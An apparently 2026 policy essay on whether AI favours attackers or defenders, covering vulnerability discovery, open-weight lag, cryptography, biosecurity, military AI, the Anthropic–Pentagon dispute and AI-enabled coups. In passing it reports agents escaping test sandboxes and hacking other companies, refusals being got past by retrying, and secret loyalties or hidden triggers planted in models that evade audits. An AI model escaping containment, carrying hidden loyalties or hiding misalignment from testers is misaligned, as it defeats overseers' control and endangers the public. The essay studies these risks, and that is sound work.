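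The model does not show how long the dangerous stage lasts, and it assumes that defenders fix a flaw as soon as they find it. History is only a limited guide to how long the stage might last. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, is reassured that the rate of deaths in conflict shows no long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. For example, nuclear missiles made it much cheaper to destroy a city, but fear of retaliation has kept anyone from using them.

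### Who pays for defence

If attackers are likely to gain first, one response is to deliberately speed up defence. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed this in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He calls this "d/acc", where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He favours technologies such as secure software, clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks, and tools that let large groups judge whether a claim is misleading. He prefers defences that no central authority has to run, because that authority might become the threat.

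Buterin does not expect the profit motive alone to produce these defensive technologies. It may fall short because, as Nielsen points out, the market neglects safety that nobody can sell. Cleaning the air in a city's underground stations, for example, protects millions of people who would never have bought that protection individually. Companies may therefore develop obedient AI as fast as customers will pay for it, while many defences are delayed until governments fund them. Nielsen doubts that societies will have as much time to adapt as they had with fire.

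Defence against hacking is the easiest case for Buterin's programme, because companies lose money when hackers break in and so have a reason to pay for protection. If defenders fall behind even there, we should expect them to fall further behind in areas where nobody profits from protection.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar model.

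Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both a more capable model and better ways of steering it and filtering out useless results. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concludes, "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

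Most software has no team like Mozilla's. Much of the internet runs on open-source code, which anyone can read and reuse, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its own scans have found in such code:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
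| Flaws that those firms confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers are known to have patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and a patch protects only the users who install it. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. Companies can patch their own code faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

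VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment. The security company counts only 217 fixes because it uses the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every patch it knows of. VulnCheck also notes that attackers had exploited just two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the figure would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time. Low figures are also normal. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) finds that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of known flaws.

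VulnCheck is more persuasive about the burden on maintainers. Of 34 reports to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project rejected 19 as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes how Anthropic, short of people to check its findings, began letting maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. A hacker can often discard a false lead by trying it, but a maintainer has to work out whether each report is real and, if it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything. More reliable AI would save maintainers much of this work.

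The ledger also lists more than 1,650 findings as duplicates, over a fifth of its public entries. VulnCheck counts these against Anthropic. If other people had found many of these flaws independently, the duplicates are evidence of the overlap that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But overlap favours defenders only if they fix the flaws they find, since an attacker with a similar AI model is likely to find any left unpatched.

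Anthropic has since widened access. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) reports that in October the company merged Glasswing and another scheme for security professionals into three levels of access. The next month it released Mythos 5.2, which was better at finding flaws and less prone to escape its test environment, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. Defenders benefit from both improvements, but neither gives volunteers more time to write patches.

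### How long the head start lasts

Restricting access to a model delays attackers only until they can download a similar one. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. In May, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of only four months in general ability.

Other estimates are similar. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two earlier open-weight models and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives 5.7 months. The true lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* argues that public tests understate the general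 gap by almost a factor of two. AISI ran its simulated break-ins on networks with no active defenders, so its results do not show how well these models would do against a well-guarded company.

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, since anyone can strip the refusals from an open-weight model. AISI hardly needed to strip them itself, because when one of the models refused a task, a few repeat attempts were enough. Z.ai gave defenders a little extra time by letting selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it released the parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

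A shorter head start for defenders can leave many more systems exposed. Suppose a million systems share a set of flaws. Defenders get an AI that can find the flaws, and attackers get it six months later. If operators patch 90% of the systems in those six months, 100,000 are still exposed when attackers get the AI. If operators patch a constant share of the remaining systems each month, a two-month head start would leave about 464,000 exposed, more than four times as many. Operators would have to patch three times as fast to get that number down to 100,000 in two months.

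Real operators are slower than those in the example. The median time to patch a flaw that attackers are already exploiting is 87 days, according to the Moody's study covered by Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. If half the remaining systems got a patch every 87 days, the results would be worse:

| Speed of patching | Still exposed after six months | Still exposed after two months |
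|---|---|---|
| 90% in six months | 10% | 46% |
| Half every 87 days | 23% | 62% |

The risk from an exposed share of 10% depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang that will attack anyone has 100,000 potential victims. A hostile state that needs to disable one specific power station has a 10% chance of finding it exposed, if the station is typical. But the systems that operators patch last are often old equipment in places like hospitals and factories, where stopping a machine to update it is expensive.

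A patch can also help attackers by showing them what was wrong. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months while users update, but the corrected code becomes public sooner. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use published fixes to attack six Firefox releases before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Even a rumour about a flaw may be enough to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) relays a programmer's account of finding a flaw with AI agents after learning only roughly what it concerned. The usual practice of telling a few trusted people about a flaw before everyone else may therefore stop working.

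Most exploitation already starts within days of a flaw becoming public, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Yet AI appeared in just 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Either AI contributes little to this speed, or investigators often cannot tell when attackers have used it.

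In late October, a run of critical flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, writes that emergency responders were under strain, which he takes as a sign that the system was working. He expects the surge in newly discovered flaws to take a long time to level off. This is roughly what Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts for the middle of the curve, where attackers and defenders are both finding many flaws. It does not show how much damage attackers will do before the curve turns down.

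### Proving that software is secure

Formal verification could also let defenders stop racing to patch software. A programmer states exactly what a program must never do, and a mathematical proof shows that it never does it. A small program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof. Formal verification used to take too much work for almost all software. The proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

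Such proofs take much less work with AI. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes how Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). Claude first had to patch flaws it had found in some of the libraries. One proof shows that certain test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

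That result is limited because a proof covers only the property that someone wrote down. A library with no memory errors, for example, can still send a password to the wrong person. Larger programs are also harder to verify. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used programs of under 200,000 lines safer candidates for verification, and recommends other measures for larger ones. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* is more hopeful that AI will let verification spread widely, though Galois sells verification services.

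Formal verification is an exception to the idea that defence especially needs reliable AI. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that it does not matter if an AI invents nonsense while writing a proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. Defenders could therefore get much of the benefit of formal verification from an AI they did not trust, though people or a well-aligned AI would still need to decide carefully what to prove.

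### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, and replacing a widely used method can take years. If a method is broken, anyone who recorded messages encrypted with it can read them, even if the sender has since switched to a more secure one.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by experts, had found two weaknesses in an old form of RSA encryption (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). OpenAI and Anthropic also found weaknesses and told the American government about them. In early December the National Security Agency asked the two companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause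 cryptography research, NYT reports*.

The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies.

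The disagreement depends on how soon somebody else would find the same weaknesses. Publishing them helps attackers if a rival would need ten years to find them, but if a rival would need only six months, a pause mostly delays the people designing replacements. The general lag of open-weight models favours Goldwasser's side, but it is a poor guide to a specialised discovery, which might need far more computing power or expert guidance than an ordinary hacking task. The NSA also has mixed interests, since it both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones.

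### Biology

A designed pathogen is harder to defend against than a software flaw because people can't be protected by sending out an update. The main defences are screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early, and developing vaccines and treatments quickly.

In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that, in computer tests, AI could redesign harmful proteins so that the screening software used by DNA suppliers often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, the researchers worked with the software's makers to update it, and the updated programs caught on average 97% of the designs most likely to keep their harmful function. This is a good result for defence, but it depended on the researchers choosing to warn the makers, and the update doesn't help if a supplier doesn't screen its orders.

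Vaccines show why easier design may help attackers more than defenders. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators did not authorise it until December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of that time, and better design by AI would hardly have shortened them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, wants to cut the whole process to 100 days. Even that is slow compared with a fast outbreak. If cases double every week and nobody slows the spread, they grow about 20,000-fold in 100 days, compared with about 140-fold in 50 days.

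Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that defenders should look for routes of attack they can cover completely. They cannot prepare a vaccine for every possible pathogen, but filters, ultraviolet light and good masks can work against airborne viruses nobody has identified. Testing sewage for unusual genetic material can also give an early warning. These defences depend more on construction budgets than on AI, so they are the kind Nielsen expects the market to neglect.

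### Persuasion

Bengio and colleagues find that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. Researchers have measured a few defences, though mostly against ordinary misinformation. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), about 2,200 Americans each talked to a chatbot that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) found that short YouTube videos about manipulation techniques made viewers about 5% better at recognising them.

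Neither study tested whether people could resist an AI that was trying to persuade them at the same time. The chatbot experiment also suggests that AI could help attackers, since a model that can talk people out of a false belief can probably talk them into one. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so an assistant that checks facts for the reader might catch some of the manipulation. The assistant would need to be aligned to the reader, and the reader would have to use it. Nobody has yet shown that this would work outside an experiment, so the claim that defence will keep pace has the least evidence in the case of persuasion.

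### When the attacker owns the strongest AI

In all these cases, defenders can hope to get the best AI before attackers do. But if the attacker is the government or company that owns the best AI, the attacker already has it. An honest owner with a six-month lead over everyone else would have time to help repair the world's software, but a dishonest one could use that time to find flaws that nobody else can find and choose which ones to report.

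In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, danger eventually falls because both sides improve. If only the attacker improves, danger keeps rising. If there are 100 flaws and the defender can find only ten, an attacker who also finds ten can use nine on average, and one who finds all 100 can use 90. Larger defence budgets help little if only the attacker has an AI good enough to find the other flaws.

Some protection would remain, because a proof checker accepts or rejects a proof regardless of who wrote it, and an air filter works regardless of who released the virus. This is a reason to take seriously Buterin's preference for defences that need no central authority. But such defences offer little protection against a government that can order a company to hand over its customers' data or arrest people who refuse to unlock their phones, because neither requires a software flaw.

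## What governments and armed forces want from AI

Governments record much of what they want from AI in weapons rules, contracts and court papers. If unreliability limits how armed forces use AI, we would expect officers to keep AI they distrust away from weapons and to use more AI as it becomes more reliable.

### American rules on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (revised 2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive is meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, and operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions off. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous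 weapons before development and again before use.

This is a written restriction on deployment. It does not ban any weapon outright, so a developer who can prove that a weapon is reliable has met one of the main conditions for using it.

It is hard to tell how much the directive restrains anyone. The 2023 revision imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense, and DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of fruitless questions about how the department was applying it. Some of the restraint came from confusion. An army colonel working on defences against drones thought the directive forbade autonomy that it expressly allowed, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*).

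In June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires military and intelligence AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. This is close to alignment with the government's goals, and the order directs agencies to prioritise research on it. But the order also directs them to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay", so Trump isn't waiting for that research to be finished before deploying AI.

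### Chinese doubts about untrustworthy AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied Chinese military writing on AI for its 2024 report *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. It found that many Chinese experts worry that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or attack their own side. They also expect untrustworthy AI to be less effective in combat, and some doubt that the Chinese military's standards and testing are good enough. Many want China to develop trustworthy AI and use it in military systems.

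These writers say that unreliability hinders deployment and that making systems trustworthy would help, much as the argument about alignment predicts. However, commanders, not these writers, decide what to deploy, and engineers who complain about poor testing may be partly motivated by wanting a bigger testing budget.

*China's Military AI Wish List*, a February 2026 follow-up from CSET, reports that the Chinese military wants AI for surveillance, especially at sea and in space, for advising commanders, and for drawing on huge volumes of public data to inform strategic decisions. In all these uses, a person can still decide whether to fire a weapon. This is weak evidence that the Chinese military does not trust AI to act alone, because any military wants better information. Bad advice from AI can still be dangerous, and CSET recommends talks with China to reduce the chance that these systems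 lead to miscalculation.

### In combat, the alternative is also unreliable

Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Most need a constant link to an operator, which jamming can cut. Remote control also typically occupies three to six people per small-drone strike. Ukrainian forces therefore routinely use AI to recognise targets and help with navigation. CSIS is inconsistent about how far Russia has gone, describing its V2U drone as the closest anyone has come to full autonomy but later writing that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

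An army may switch to unreliable AI if the alternative fails more often. Suppose, using invented figures, that jamming stops 70 of every 100 remote-controlled drones and the other 30 hit their targets. Of every 100 autonomous drones, 50 hit the right target, 40 miss and 10 hit something else. An army that counts only successful strikes will switch to the autonomous drones. The mistakes may deter an army, but only if they harm its own side or it cares about the civilians they kill.

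Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions. Leaving those decisions to humans allows an army to use AI it does not fully trust, but it may also leave a gap in the rules. CSIS wants Directive 3000.09 to cover targeting software explicitly, because people still tend to apply it to drones and missiles, while the software that commands them increasingly selects the targets.

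CSIS also argues that the United States should start experimenting in exercises now, because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" while Russia learns from combat. The Pentagon is already spending heavily. Its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the budget request for 2027 was about $54 billion. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials are now working to establish a command for such warfare. The increase in funding makes it hard to argue that distrust of AI is keeping the Pentagon out of autonomous warfare, although it does not measure how far the Pentagon trusts AI, since much of the money will buy drones.

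### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's terms for the military, which allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, as Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

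In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance partly because Claude might also be unreliable there, collecting more about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

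Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The court later noted that he was contradicting himself by threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

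Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. In a four-page justification, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war and had demanded a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. Two days after the date on his justification, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

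OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time of the ban. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in it were "safety theater". TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure, while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Some employees of both companies also supported Anthropic in court. An appeals court order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) cites evidence that Anthropic gained financially from refusing, including Amodei's remark to staff that the public saw them as heroes and that their app was second in the App Store.

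Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, and that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. It also noted that agencies were still discussing with Anthropic how to use its newer Mythos model. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

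On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The judges considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said it probably would. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude stands in the meantime.

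### When a refusal counts as a fault

The Pentagon's main complaint was about who decides how the military uses Claude, and it would have made the same complaint about a flawless model. In the negotiations, Anthropic warned that Claude was not reliable enough for some uses, and the Pentagon wanted permission for them anyway. This counts against the idea that armed forces are very reluctant to use AI they cannot rely on. But the Pentagon might not have acted on that permission, and a new autonomous weapon built on Claude would still have had to meet the requirements of Directive 3000.09.

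Better alignment would weaken Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which is partly that the AI could make mistakes. The objection to mass surveillance is mostly about the intentions of whoever owns the AI. Better alignment would do much less to answer it, because a more dependable Claude would make mass surveillance easier.

Military planners, however, can find a tool that might refuse as hard to rely on as one that might fail. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier who reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. The concern is real, since soldiers could die if a company withdrew a system during a battle. Removing refusals also has a harmless precedent. In 2025 the government's disease control agency found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic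 helped to fix the problem.

Trump's June memorandum turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit the government's use of their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026)). The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and holds commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it. Suppliers could then do little to prevent misuse by the state, so protection would depend on the law and on officials' willingness to obey it.

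### Proposals to slow down

The 2026 campaign to slow AI development grew partly out of fear that companies were losing control. A week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked other companies, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

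Amodei did ask for one in September, to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei opposes a general pause, but in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

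Governments have so far offered less. On 29 September, companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Reuters reported in December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither commitment limits how fast they develop AI. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on 30 November that he would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, risk disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use.

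Critics of pacing warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is plausible, since a large company can afford assessments and waiting periods more easily than a small one. But whether slowing down would reduce the danger is a separate question. Another objection is that rivals, especially in China, would not slow down.

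If AI were easy to control, some arguments for restraint would weaken more than others, and Burnham's would weaken the most. He warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction, and wants countries to agree that people must always stay in control. Easy control would remove his main fear, though disclosure and independent checks would still be useful against misuse. Amodei's argument would lose only about half its support, because institutions would still need time to adapt even if safety research had caught up. He also fears that people will use AI for hacking and biological attacks, which reliable control would not stop.

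Altman's case for pacing AI development depends the least on the risk of losing control of AI. He said companies might have to pace development to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A hospital needs time to patch its computers whether the AI attacking them is obeying a criminal or has escaped from a laboratory. But he called an AI's escape the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and it led OpenAI to pause training. If alignment prevented such incidents, much of the case for pacing would remain, but it would probably have fewer powerful supporters.

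### Fear of others as a reason to race

Fear of misuse can also make people develop AI faster. A government that trusts itself with very powerful AI, but not its rival, has a reason to build it first. The government need not have bad intentions, and its rival may reason the same way. The same applies to the head of an AI company who distrusts the other companies.

Suppose a government counts an AI accident as a loss of 100 and domination by its rival as a loss of 50. Racing makes the rival 30 percentage points less likely to win, which is worth 15. If racing also adds 20 points to the chance of an accident, it costs 20, so the government holds back. Better alignment could change that decision in two ways:

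- It could halve the added accident risk. Racing would then cost 10 and still be worth 15.
- It could make the rival's AI a more dependable weapon. If domination by the rival now counted as a loss of 80, preventing it would be worth 24, and the government would race even at the original accident risk.

These numbers are invented, but the motive appears in policy. The goal of Trump's memorandum is a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. CSIS compares being first to build the software for autonomous warfare to being first to build a nuclear weapon.

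Someone who fears a rival's misuse can instead try to slow the rival. Shortly before the July letter, Amodei warned about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wanted a crackdown on copying models through industrial-scale distillation. His September call for a slowdown is consistent with this position, as long as American companies do not slow down much more than their rivals.

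Rivals can also agree on limits because they fear each other's working weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles, though neither feared losing control of its own. Governments could therefore still have reason to sign a treaty limiting AI that they could control. But such a treaty would be harder to verify, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a government could secretly copy an AI model or give it a new military task without any visible change.

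CSET thinks the United States and China are unlikely to make binding commitments on AI that advises commanders, but that talks could help establish minimum technical standards. Such standards could prevent an unintended war, but they could also make both armies more willing to use the AI if one side chose to start a war.

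## How loyal AI could concentrate power

Anyone who tries to seize power illegally needs other people to help, or at least to stay out of the way. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, police have to make arrests, and officials have to keep the government running. If AI that obeyed one person could do this work, that person would need to persuade far fewer people. How much this would raise the risk depends on how often soldiers, police and officials have stopped someone from taking power.

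### Why seizing power takes cooperation

In *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh examines 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. Officers find it hard to tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous (The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Seizing Power*). Successful plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them, according to a review in Australian Outlook.

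President Yoon Suk-yeol of South Korea declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and soldiers and police helped to defeat the attempt by being slow to carry out orders. The Constitutional Court's ruling, translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025), found that he told the army's special forces to break down parliament's doors and drag out the members before enough of them had gathered to vote. Police blocked the entrances, and some members climbed over walls to get in. Parliament still voted to lift martial law, which the court attributed to public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police".

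Fear of prison, as well as conscience, can make soldiers and police hesitate, but an AI has no prison sentence to fear. In February 2026 a court sentenced Yoon to life in prison and convicted five former military and police officials, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. According to The Asia Business Daily, the court held that commanders who recognised their orders as insurrection could not escape responsibility by blaming their superiors.

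A leader can also replace people who refuse. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against protesters. The Chinese authorities imprisoned him, and his army took part in the crackdown under someone else. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office, and the next official in line carried out the order that evening. But the departures caused an outcry, and Nixon resigned ten months later. Replacing people takes time and attracts attention, whereas a leader who controlled an AI's training might remove its objections without anyone outside noticing.

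Past uprisings give a rough idea of how much disobedience matters. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, studied 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Where the regime responded with violence, campaigns were more than four times as likely to succeed if its security forces defected on a large scale. This may be partly because soldiers also abandon rulers who are already losing. Large-scale defections occurred in only 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, so many rulers lost even though their forces mostly stayed loyal. Loyal AI forces would remove an important obstacle for a would-be dictator, but other obstacles would remain.

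Protesters also cannot count on winning soldiers over. The evidence that nonviolent campaigns increase defections is limited and mixed, according to *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2026).

### How AI could replace that cooperation

In *AI-enabled coups* (April 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could make human helpers unnecessary for a coup. They consider AI that surpasses top experts at tasks such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and identify three dangers: AI workforces openly loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

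An institution could adopt an openly loyal AI workforce without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army under threat from a rival hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots will obey some illegal orders.

Copies of one AI also tend to behave more alike than people do. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only 12% of the time. If 20 copies of one AI replace them, and that AI has a 90% chance of obeying, all 20 will obey about 90% of the time. (The numbers are invented, and the real difference would be smaller because officers watch one another.) But if the developers had trained the AI to refuse, the plotter could not look for a more willing copy.

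A hidden loyalty would be harder to guard against. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a 2026 summary of a paper by Kwon and colleagues, defines it as a loyalty to a particular person, company or state that somebody has deliberately given a model without disclosing it to its users or auditors. The head of an AI company could order obedient AI researchers to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model could pass it on to its successors, and an army could eventually buy one of them.

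Something similar has happened on a small scale, perhaps by accident. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said it had not intended this. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside audits mostly missed loyalties planted for the experiment, while checks of the training data caught them.

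A model that responds to a hidden trigger is much simpler than one that schemes on someone's behalf in every situation. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider hidden triggers already feasible but think current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme this broadly. That may soon change, since models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when somebody is testing them, according to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*.

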